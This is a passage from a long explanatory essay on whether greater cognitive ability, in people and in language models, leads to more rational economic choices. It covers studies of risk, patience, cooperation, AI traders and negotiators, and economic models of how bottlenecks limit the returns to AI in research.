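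Only five students in the second study made any errors when asked which of two average payoffs was larger, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. Students with higher cognitive ability may have been more likely to work out the averages without being asked. In a small third study, students became more patient when they had to write down a reason for each choice.

As a contrast, the researchers gave students 200 pesos each to share with an anonymous classmate and found no clear link between ability and selfishness, as one would expect if generosity is a preference. Shapiro and Benjamin report in an early draft, *Does Cognitive Ability Reduce Psychological Bias?*, whose subjects included Harvard undergraduates, that even the most able subjects showed significant biases.

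### Errors that look like caution

Lilleholt (2019), in *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, combined 97 studies, with more than 90,000 subjects, of gambles in which people could win but not lose. Higher cognitive ability was weakly associated with lower risk aversion. He found no relationship across 41 studies of gambles in which people could either win or lose, or across 12 studies of gambles in which they could only lose.

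Even the weak link between cognitive ability and risk aversion may be an illusion, according to Andersson, Tyran and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*. They imagine Ann and Beth, who have identical tastes, except that Beth sometimes makes mistakes and Ann never does. Suppose each makes ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, and their tastes call for the safer one twice. If Beth gets one choice in five wrong, she takes the safer gamble 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 times on average. She looks more cautious than Ann because she has more chances to pick the safer gamble by mistake than the riskier one. On a list where the same tastes call for the safer gamble eight times, Beth takes it only 6.8 times on average and looks bolder.

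Andersson and colleagues gave both kinds of list to a large sample of Danes. More able people appeared less risk-averse on one list and more risk-averse on the other. When the researchers allowed the rate of errors to vary with ability, the relationship between ability and risk aversion disappeared, but less able people still chose more erratically.

The Chilean list has this weakness. A student who cared only about the average payoff would take the sure 250 pesos in just one question out of five, so a student who answered at random would look cautious. The questions about waiting are lopsided in the same way, but the answers in the second study suggest that few students chose at random. Only 3 of the 81 preferred 450 pesos next week to 500 now, far fewer than random answers would have produced. The evidence that people with higher cognitive ability are more patient is therefore stronger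 than the evidence that they are more willing to take risks.

If ability mainly reduces random errors, it still improves choices.

### Abler people and losses

Chapman and colleagues' survey, which found that many Americans tolerate losses, also included a nine-question test of cognitive ability. People who scored higher tended to be less risk-averse over gains (a correlation of −0.30) but more loss-averse (+0.20). So they were closer to the rational-actor ideal when they could only win, but when they could lose, many departed from it by being loss-averse rather than loss-tolerant.

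| Choice | Lowest third in ability | Highest third in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted bets with a positive average payoff | 74% | 65% |
| Accepted bets with a negative average payoff | 60% | 35% |
| Chose the option with the higher average payoff, all questions | 56% | 66% |

In the upper two rows, where the bets could either win or lose, people with higher cognitive ability turned down far more of the bad bets but also more of the good ones. Chloe, who refused the coin-toss bet, behaved like the higher-ability people in this sample. That doesn't prove she was right, but it makes it less likely that she would accept the bet if her test score were somewhat higher.

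*Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) used a wider survey of the American population to measure 21 aspects of economic behaviour. People of higher ability were more patient, less overconfident, more generous and less inclined to punish others. Overconfidence is a false belief, so one would hope that ability reduces it. The greater generosity of higher-ability people does not support the idea that they are closer to a selfish homo economicus. The survey found two separate kinds of risk aversion, and ability was related to only one of them.

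### Consistency and wealth

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) compared the choices of adults in Dutch households with their wealth. Each person made 25 decisions about dividing tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time, which let the researchers score how consistent each person's choices were.

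Choi and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. According to an earlier version of their paper, they controlled for factors including current and past income, education, family structure, risk tolerance and personality.

This is good evidence that something about decision-making matters beyond how much people earn, but it is weaker evidence about cause. Wealth may make people more consistent, since money worries can distract them. Careful people may also both concentrate on experiments and keep track of their savings. In addition, testing consistency is different from testing cognitive ability.

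### Test scores and earnings

In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze pooled studies that followed people over many years and found a correlation of about 0.23 between intelligence and later income. If both follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random earns more about 57 percent of the time. That is a real advantage, but other causes account for about 95 percent of the variation in income.

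The link between IQ and wealth is less clear. The same year, Jay Zagorsky reported on an American survey that had followed thousands of people since their youth. Each extra IQ point was associated with a few hundred dollars more income a year, but he found no clear link with wealth after adjusting for other differences between people.

Much of the raw link between cognitive ability and earnings may be confounding, where a third factor affects both. Suppose a rich family has two children who score 110 and 120 on a cognitive test and grow up to earn $60,000 and $62,000. A poor family's children score 90 and 100 and earn $40,000 and $42,000. Across all four children, an extra 10 points goes with $8,400 more income, but within each family it goes with only $2,000. The other $6,400 comes from other advantages the rich family gave its children.

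Comparing siblings removes the influences they share. *Who is “Behavioral”?* (Benjamin and Shapiro, 2005), an early draft of the Chilean paper, made this comparison with American survey data. Even within families and at the same labour income, people with lower scores accumulated fewer assets, participated less in financial markets, and were more likely to smoke or be obese. These outcomes depend heavily on people's own choices, so the result supports the idea that ability improves decisions.

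Siblings still differ in health, effort and friends, any of which could affect both scores and savings, so sibling comparisons can overstate the effect of ability. They can also understate it, because test scores contain random error, which makes up a larger share of the score difference between two siblings than of that between two strangers.

Natural experiments use something that changes ability for reasons unrelated to family background. Iodine deficiency in the womb harms the developing brain, and in 1924 an American company began selling iodised salt nationwide. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimated that the salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Achyuta Adhvaryu and colleagues compared people born just before and just after iodised salt was introduced, in states with more and less deficiency. They estimated that iodine raised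 incomes by 11 percent, mostly through its effect on young women.

This is some of the best evidence that ability causes better outcomes, though iodine also affects physical health. It doesn't show that better decisions were the reason, because an abler worker can earn more by writing better software or making fewer mistakes on a production line, without choosing her job or pension any more wisely. A large rise in IQ also had a fairly modest effect, and it mainly helped people who had been held back by a deficiency.

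### Ability among top earners

Sweden tested nearly all its young men for military service, which lets researchers compare scores with later pay. In 2023 Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol published an analysis of 59,000 of these men. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

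In Sweden, average ability stops rising with pay among top earners, which may mean that very high pay depends more on luck, connections or ambition than on reasoning. But this plateau may be peculiar to Sweden. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö examined similar records from Norway and Finland and found that the relationship between ability and pay became steeper near the top. Even in Sweden, a plateau in average ability doesn't mean that extra ability is worthless to an individual top earner.

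### Groups of able people

A group's results depend on how its members deal with one another as well as on how well each one reasons. Economists often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. In one version, each player earns $4 if both cooperate and $2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns $5.

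A player who wants only money earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other player does. Two players who understand this and play once earn $2 each, while two who misunderstand the game and cooperate earn $4 each, so better reasoning halves the pair's earnings. Neither of the players who refused could have earned more by changing only their own choice. To do better, they would need a contract, some concern for each other, or another round.

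Suppose that after each round, partners have a three-in-four chance of playing together again, so the game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate expect to earn 4 × $4 = $16 each. A player who refuses at the start, and whose partner never cooperates again, expects $5 + 3 × $2 = $11. Cooperating now earns more, but players have to look ahead and give up the extra $1 they could get by refusing in the first round.

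In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped subjects by their scores on a reasoning test and had each group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation started at similar rates, then rose almost to its maximum among the higher scorers and declined among the lower scorers. When the researchers reduced the chance of another round, the difference disappeared, so the higher scorers were responding to incentives rather than simply being nicer.

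In a later experiment, Proto and colleagues mixed people of different cognitive ability. Average earnings were higher than when the groups played separately. The less able players gained from having more able partners, who made fewer errors in carrying out their strategies. But the more able players earned less than when they played only with each other.

Some people with high cognitive ability behave selfishly when nothing stops them. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested 446 residents of Tokyo suburbs in 2014 and found 31 who kept everything for themselves in a series of games. These 31 had high IQs, tended to deliberate before deciding, and restrained themselves when others could punish them. Whether a group gains from more intelligence therefore depends partly on its rules and on whether its members expect to meet again.

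### Beyond the human range

Comparing people of different cognitive ability gives only weak evidence about what much greater capability would do, for people or for AI, partly because people compete with each other. If an abler applicant gets a job that somebody else would have got, her ability raises her own income by much more than it raises total output. If everyone's ability rose by the same amount, they still couldn't all get the better job.

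The people in these studies also have similar brains and the same number of hours in a day, and each can be in only one place at a time. An AI system that runs as thousands of copies differs from people in ways that they don't differ from each other. The studies can measure the value of higher ability among people, but they provide little evidence about how such a system would fare.

The relationship between ability and performance also may not keep the same slope at higher ability. Suppose less able borrowers find the cheapest of five loans 80 percent of the time and more able borrowers 90 percent. Extending that line would eventually predict a success rate above 100 percent, but an even more able adviser could improve on the second group by at most 10 percentage points.

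A study can also understate the effect of ability. Suppose a problem takes 12 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. Someone who gets each step right half the time will solve it once in about 4,100 attempts, and someone who gets 60 percent of steps right will solve it once in about 460. In a study with a few dozen subjects, people at either level would almost certainly fail, and ability would seem to make no difference. A machine that got 99 percent of the steps right would solve the problem 89 percent of the time.

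## Do more capable AI models choose more rationally?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let researchers approximate an experiment they can't run on people, which is to substantially raise a subject's intelligence and then repeat the same questions. Companies release the models in several sizes and replace them every year or so, and a researcher can give the same problem to each version hundreds of times. Differences in family background and schooling, which complicate comparisons between people, don't arise. But a newer model has usually had different training as well as more of it, so it may differ from its predecessor in more than capability.

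### Better beliefs and more human tastes

Bini and colleagues tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 on 16 classic problems from psychology. The models came from four families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama), and each family included a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one.

Ten of the problems concerned beliefs. One type tested whether a model knows that small samples vary more. For example, a hospital with 15 births a day will have more than 60 percent boys on about 15 percent of days, while one with 45 births a day will have that many on only 7 percent. The other six concerned preferences, including loss aversion, present bias and different responses to the same money described in two ways. Each model answered each problem 100 times. Bini and colleagues classed an answer as human-like if it was the irrational answer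 that most people give.

| Large model | Preference problems with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief problems with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer and larger models had more rational beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief problems correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. But newer and larger models had less rational, more human-like preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six preference problems, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one.

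Six of the models were also tested on the forecasting task in which people overextrapolate. The large models' forecasts correctly reflected how much of the last value would carry over to the next, while the small models overestimated it, as people do. Even the large models overestimated it when forecasting five periods ahead. Giving them the exact formula behind the series made their forecasts of the next value worse, though it makes no difference to people's forecasts.

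The belief problems have right answers, so the improvement on them supports the premise that more capability removes errors. The preference problems are harder to interpret. On the loss-aversion problem, a bet much like the one Chloe refused, GPT-4 always gave the answer classed as rational, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answer 88 percent of the time. No test on people has shown that Chloe was wrong, so GPT-4 may not have chosen better. But GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro also reversed their choice every time when the same money was described differently, which is hard to defend as a matter of taste. Both descriptions were in the same prompt, although with instructions to treat them separately.

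Size is also an imperfect measure of capability. GPT-4o, which counted as the smaller model in its family, scored higher than GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only a point below Gemini 1.5 Pro. Companies have since replaced all 12 models, so the results cover only one generation of models.

### Human feedback and instructions

Bini and colleagues suggest separate causes for the two trends. Companies train models on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. If those people have the usual human attitudes to risk, the model may acquire them. More data and computing power, meanwhile, help a model find statistical regularities, which would improve its beliefs.

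They did not test this conjecture, and later evidence casts some doubt on the first half. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared open models at successive stages of training. They found no systematic effect on risky choices from training on preferred answers. The differences seemed to arise earlier, when the models learned to imitate worked examples.

Instructions had modest effects on the models' answers. When Bini and colleagues told the models to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the share of rational answers rose by about 4 percentage points on preference problems and 3 points on belief problems. Telling them to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share on preference problems by about 4 points.

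More detailed help did not improve the models' answers. On three problems about prospect theory, a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility had no benefit. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by about 29 points. Bini and colleagues blame information overload. The summary may also have steered the models towards the mistakes it warned against.

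### Had the models seen the questions before?

Language models learn from textbooks and websites that have reprinted the classic problems many times, along with the usual human answers and explanations of what is wrong with those answers. A model may solve a belief problem because it has memorised the solution, or give the human answer to a preference problem because its training text included reports that most people choose it. Better memorisation could produce both trends that Bini and colleagues found.

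Memorization can't explain the forecasting results, because Bini and colleagues generated 600 new random series for each experiment and the larger models still did better. Other researchers have altered the classic problems. The economist John Horton translated old experiments into other languages and changed the goods involved, and the models showed the same patterns, according to Maresca's (2026) review in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles that resembled the famous ones.

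These checks make word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model may still recognise the type of problem. This hardly matters to a user when the problem is about beliefs, since a model that recognises a base-rate problem and applies Bayes's rule to new numbers is useful however it learned to. It matters more when the problem is about preferences, because the model may be reporting what most people chose in 1979 instead of working out what would suit the user.

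### Consistent until the wording changes

In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the kind of budget test that the school cook failed. The model scored higher for consistency than human subjects in choices about risk, delay, food and sharing money. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that this result was highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

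*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in investment choices. The models traded off risk and return coherently, much like textbook rational agents, but economically irrelevant features of the question still affected their choices.

Whether an outcome is described as a gain or a loss is one such feature. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) gave models a choice between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other wording described the safe option as 400 people dying for certain. The study used four such scenarios, and in some runs the model could first read up to four cards about the options' costs, timing and worst cases. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the wording described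 gains.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Among students who opened no more than one card, the gap was 19 points, smaller than any model's gap without cards. The comparison is rough because each student saw each scenario in only one wording. The cards may also have narrowed the models' gaps without improving their reasoning. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, and the models already chose the safe option nearly every time with gain wording, so they could change only the answers to the loss wording.

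### Models that reason before they answer

All six of those models answered directly. Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and on some tests they behave very differently.

Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles and compared their choices with those of an agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1. For leading models not trained to reason, the correlations were below 0.5. For people, the correlation was 0.14, partly because the study used gambles on which people tend not to follow the average payoff. Whether a gamble was worded as a gain or a loss barely affected the reasoning models, but it affected the other models more than it affected people.

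Training in mathematics seemed to be the main cause. A small Qwen model with this training behaved like the reasoning models, while the general version of the same model didn't.

Always taking the higher average payoff is only one way to be rational. If Chloe let a model that follows this rule choose for her and forgot to mention how she felt about losses, it might well accept the bet she had refused.

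Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models follow the axioms of expected utility and found that they did so more often when they reasoned first. In a closer study of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, they found that it chose almost exactly by average payoff and showed little loss aversion, but strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. The four large models that Bini and colleagues tested also preferred known odds every time.

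Suppose one bag holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Someone who prefers to draw from the first bag whether the prize is for red or for black is acting as if each colour had less than an even chance in the second bag, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%.

Reasoning also did not make the model's attitude to risk stable. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to be afraid, it almost stopped gambling.

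Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no benefit from reasoning. He gave seven models 30 management problems, each in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger a bias. He measured how far the average answer moved between the two versions as a share of the scale, so a shift from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale scores 0.2. GPT-5.1 scored 0.30 when it reasoned and 0.24 when it didn't. Reasoning models scored slightly worse in all four families, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and none reliably improved as it reasoned for longer.

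Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, was the only bias that clearly affected the models in the same direction as people. Changing how a problem was framed moved the models in the opposite direction from people. Telling a model to repeat every number in the problem before answering reduced anchoring on all five problems that tested it, but five is too few to be sure of the effect.

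Both Ge and colleagues and Kraishan tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so their results probably conflict because they used different problems. Training in mathematics teaches a model to multiply a gamble's payoffs by their probabilities, but a manager's decision about how much to invest in a failing project offers no such calculation. Ability similarly helps people most when a problem has a right answer and something alerts them to the trap. GPT-5.1 also used only about 117 tokens (words or parts of words) to reason about each of Kraishan's problems, whatever limit he set, so his results reveal little about what longer reasoning might do.

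### Fairness and cooperation

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had the small model Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game. As proposer, it offered close to half, which was more generous than a selfish player would be. As responder, it accepted almost any offer above zero, so it was less willing than most people to punish a low one.

A second model, Qwen2.5-32B, weighed losses 1.54 times as heavily as gains, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for people. When the researchers told it to play as a man named Joseph or a woman named Kelly, the figure fell to 0.80 for both, so losses counted for less than gains. The original 1.54 was probably not a settled preference, since assigning a persona was enough to reverse the model's loss aversion.

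Reasoning can also reduce what a group earns. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less in economic games than models that answered directly, and were less willing to punish players who broke the group's norms. Groups that included reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 cooperated less over repeated rounds and earned less in total. Proto and colleagues had found that more intelligent groups of people cooperated more and earned more when they expected to meet again.

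### AI traders

Asset markets are a harder test of AI traders than a well-designed auction, where random bids do about as well as people.

In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI agents traded an asset whose future payments were worth 14, its fundamental value. The price rose above that in the early rounds and later fell back, as it often does with human traders. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that the outcome depended on the model. Qwen3-14B produced large speculative bubbles like those of human subjects, while more capable models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, forecast that the price would match the fundamental value. In markets with bubbles, fewer agents mentioned the fundamental value when explaining their forecasts, and more extrapolated aggressively from recent price rises.

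Forecasting the fundamental price works well when the other traders do the same, but a better forecaster would predict the bubble when other people are bidding the price up.

AI traders can also respond sensibly to incentives. Maresca simulated a prediction market in which agents could bet on an event or keep their money elsewhere. They put 75 percent of their wealth into bets when the event was four days away, but only 17 percent when it was two years away, since the money could earn more elsewhere in the meantime. The two-year share rose to 62 percent when the bets paid interest.

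### AI negotiators

Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a similar problem with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. Liang and Xu worked out how rational agents would bargain and compared 9,840 negotiations with that standard.

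The agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time. The most capable models captured 98.9 percent of the possible gains and the weakest 91.0 percent. The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the most capable never did. This is good evidence that capability prevents errors, since no sensible owner wants an agent to sign a contract that loses money.

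The better models also took longer, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the weakest. Rational agents would have needed only 1.25. If each extra round reduced the deal's value by 10 percent, the better models would still capture slightly more of the possible gains, roughly 78 percent against 76. If it reduced the value by 20 percent, the weaker models would capture more, about 62 percent against 60. Liang and Xu also cite inventory experiments in which more capable models overthought the problem and chose less rationally.

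Capability was a less reliable predictor of who got the gains. When GPT-5-mini replaced the stronger GPT-5.2 as buyer against the same seller, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. But across companies, Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27 percent of the gains as a seller, while Google's kept 48 percent. The level of patience specified in each agent's prompt had the largest influence on the split, and the owner can set it for free.

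Some of the models' weaknesses are strategic. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, when Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted, the agents represented these preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the result. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models conceded more when they were in a strong position than in a weak one.

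In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend and could not intervene. In the market whose deals were carried out, every agent used the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company also ran parallel markets in which some employees had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

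The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 preferred Haiku's. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, Opus would have led by at least that much about one time in six.

A higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer, but $18.63 when both sides had Opus, so much of the advantage would disappear if everyone upgraded. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. These extra deals could benefit everyone involved, though Haiku agents might otherwise have made some of them.

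## How much does intelligence add when other inputs are scarce?

An AI agent can negotiate a good price for steel, but the buyer still has to wait for the mill to make it. The argument that more intelligence means better outcomes assumes that inputs such as steel, time and experiments don't limit the result, or that intelligence can overcome those limits. Economists have a standard way to calculate how much a shortage of one input limits the value of another, and some have recently applied it to AI.

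### Two stages of a project

Suppose a laboratory takes six months to design a battery and another six months to test it, so it completes one battery a year. If AI reduces the design time to almost nothing, the laboratory completes nearly two a year. A better AI adds almost nothing more, because testing still takes six months. Design and testing are complementary inputs, meaning more of one makes the other more valuable but cannot fully replace it. Testing has become a bottleneck, an input that limits output however much the others improve.

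The laboratory's overall speed is the harmonic mean of its speeds at the two stages, a and b:

2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Other kinds of average give very different answers. In the table, testing speed stays at 1 while design gets faster.

| Design speed | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Slower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
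| Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 2 | 1 |

A single formula covers all four columns:

((a^θ + b^θ) / 2)^(1/θ)

The result is the arithmetic mean when θ is 1 and the harmonic mean when θ is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as θ nears zero, and the slower of the two speeds as θ becomes very negative. When θ is below zero, improving one stage alone eventually stops helping.

### Jones's model of research

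Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses this formula to answer Amodei's question about how much being smarter would help. He treats research as a large number of tasks, from forming a hypothesis to running a centrifuge, and makes the rate of progress proportional to

(∫ r(j)^θ dj)^(1/θ)

where r(j) is the output of task j. People can do every task and machines can do some of them. "Machines" include AI, but also microscopes and particle accelerators. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines so as to make the fastest progress. The result depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and θ, which measures the strength of the bottlenecks.

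The marginal return to machine intelligence equals the machines' share of research spending. Pay accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, which leaves at most a third for machines. Making the machines 1 percent more productive therefore speeds up progress by at most about a third of a percent.

For large improvements, suppose θ is −1. The time a project takes is then the sum of the times for its tasks, as in the battery laboratory. If the laboratory divides its budget in the best way, tasks that take a third of the money also take a third of the time. If machines became infinitely capable at their present tasks, that third of the time would vanish and the work would go 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also spend the money it saved on more researchers, making the human tasks go 1.5 times as fast. Progress would therefore be 1.5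 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast. Machines that were only 100 times better would achieve most of that gain, making progress 2.04 times as fast.

Even 2.25 is too high, because much of the spending on things other than pay goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, perfecting AI removes a sixth of the time and frees a sixth of the money, making progress 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as fast.

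AI can raise the ceiling much further by taking over tasks that people do now. If R is the share of the original time that remains when AI's tasks take no time at all, the ceiling is

(1/R)^(1 − 1/θ)

The table shows the ceiling for three values of θ. In the last three rows, all the present machine tasks also become instantaneous.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely capable | R | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 |
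|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of present machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.3 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| All present machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| Also 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| Also 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| Also 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 58 | 225 | 3,375 |

When θ is −1, AI must take over slightly more than half of human research tasks to speed up progress tenfold, however intelligent it is. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

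The ceiling of 225 depends on microscopes and buildings becoming infinitely productive along with AI. If half of the tasks machines do now stay as they are, those tasks still take a sixth of the original time, and the ceiling falls to about 18.

A small acceleration in growth would still matter a lot if it lasted. Jones notes that productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year was enough to transform living standards after the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying that rate by 1.44 gives 2.6 percent. After 150 years at the higher rate, people would be about 47 times as well off as today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

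Faster research in a few fields would not speed up growth across the whole economy by as much. Suppose a household spends half its income on manufactured goods and half on care for an elderly parent, and always wants them in the same proportion. If the goods became free, the household could afford at most twice as much of both. Slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow fields then hold back the economy, which Jones calls a "double bottleneck".

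### Where the estimate of θ comes from

The value of −1 comes from a 2019 study of teams by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. In each field, they compared the impact of papers and patents with the past records of the people who produced them. θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields, and about −1 in the median field. It would have been high if one star could make up for weaker teammates.

The study varied the people on a team, not the capability of its machines. Jones thinks the same principles hold for machines, but there are reasons to doubt that the number does. A brilliant chemist doesn't have time to do all of a mediocre colleague's work, whereas a machine that can run as thousands of copies does. The best scientists also aren't millions of times better than their colleagues, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when one input improves that much.

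Jones also offers less formal evidence. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast. Likewise, AlphaFold's huge advance in predicting protein structures did not by itself make drug development much faster. These examples are good evidence that θ is below zero, since a vast improvement in even a small task would otherwise have sped up the whole field enormously, but we can't infer from them whether θ is −0.5 or −2.

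Another of his tests is to ask what happens when somebody makes a mistake. If one faulty seal destroys a rocket, excellent work on the other parts can't make up for it, and θ can't be above zero. The same is true of software that must run without a fault. So a field can have severe bottlenecks even when all of its tasks are cognitive, but a sufficiently broad AI could do all of those tasks.

### Intelligence and physical work

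The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide work into tasks that someone could do remotely and tasks that require a physical presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. Kording's plain-language account, *Intelligence saturation*, gives the example of a baseball player. A smarter brain would help the player judge the ball, but some balls would still be too far away or too fast for his muscles.

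Their formula for total output, Y, combines physical output, P, with intelligence output, I:

Y = (τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on physical output, and ρ plays the same role as Jones's θ. If ρ is negative and P stays fixed, output cannot exceed τ^(1/ρ) × P, however much intelligence the economy has. If ρ is positive, output can grow without limit as intelligence increases.

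Nobody has measured ρ for these two kinds of work, so Kording and Marinescu borrow a figure from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is about 0.6. When one input becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the other, firms' relative use of it rises by only about 6 percent. An elasticity of 0.6 gives a ρ of about −0.67. Kording and Marinescu set τ at 0.20 for illustration.

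Suppose the economy starts with one unit of each kind of output. With their figures, which include a physical weight of 0.20, unlimited intelligence would multiply total output by about 11. That ceiling falls to just under 5 with a physical weight of 0.35, which they also try, and rises to about 32 with a weight of 0.10. If the weight stays at 0.20 but the elasticity is 0.9, the highest value they consider for complements, the ceiling is about two million. Unless somebody measures the weight and the elasticity, the claim that returns to intelligence eventually saturate is therefore compatible with almost any forecast.

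Kording and Marinescu cite the history of computers as evidence of saturation. The price of computing halved about every two years for decades, but information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. This shows that cheap calculation alone can't transform an economy. But the computers of the 1990s could do only a narrow range of tasks, so their record is a better guide to the second row of Jones's table than to the last.

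Higher output may not mean higher wages. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, AI takes over remote work and people move into physical jobs. Wages rise at first, because AI makes physical workers more productive, and then fall as more people compete for those jobs. If virtual services can easily replace physical ones, total output rises more but wages fall further during the transition. Whether more intelligence makes things better could therefore depend on whether we judge by output or by wages.

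### Can intelligence widen the bottleneck?

The most important reply to these models is that more capable AI can do a larger share of tasks. Jones varies capability and share separately, but he acknowledges that a laboratory will give a task to a machine once it produces more per dollar than a person. If a researcher costs $60 an hour, an AI that works a tenth as fast is worth using when it costs less than $6 an hour. Better and cheaper AI would therefore move a field down the rows of Jones's table.

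Physical tasks are the difficult case. According to figures that Kording and Marinescu cite, the price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, a fivefold fall in 30 years. They say the price of AI for a given task halves about every six months, which amounts to a fivefold fall in about 14 months. A reader of Kording's article replied that a lack of intelligence may be the main thing holding robots back, in which case better AI would speed up physical work too. The reader has a point, since the price of a robot arm is a poor guide to what the arm could do with better software. But more capable robots still couldn't make cells grow faster.

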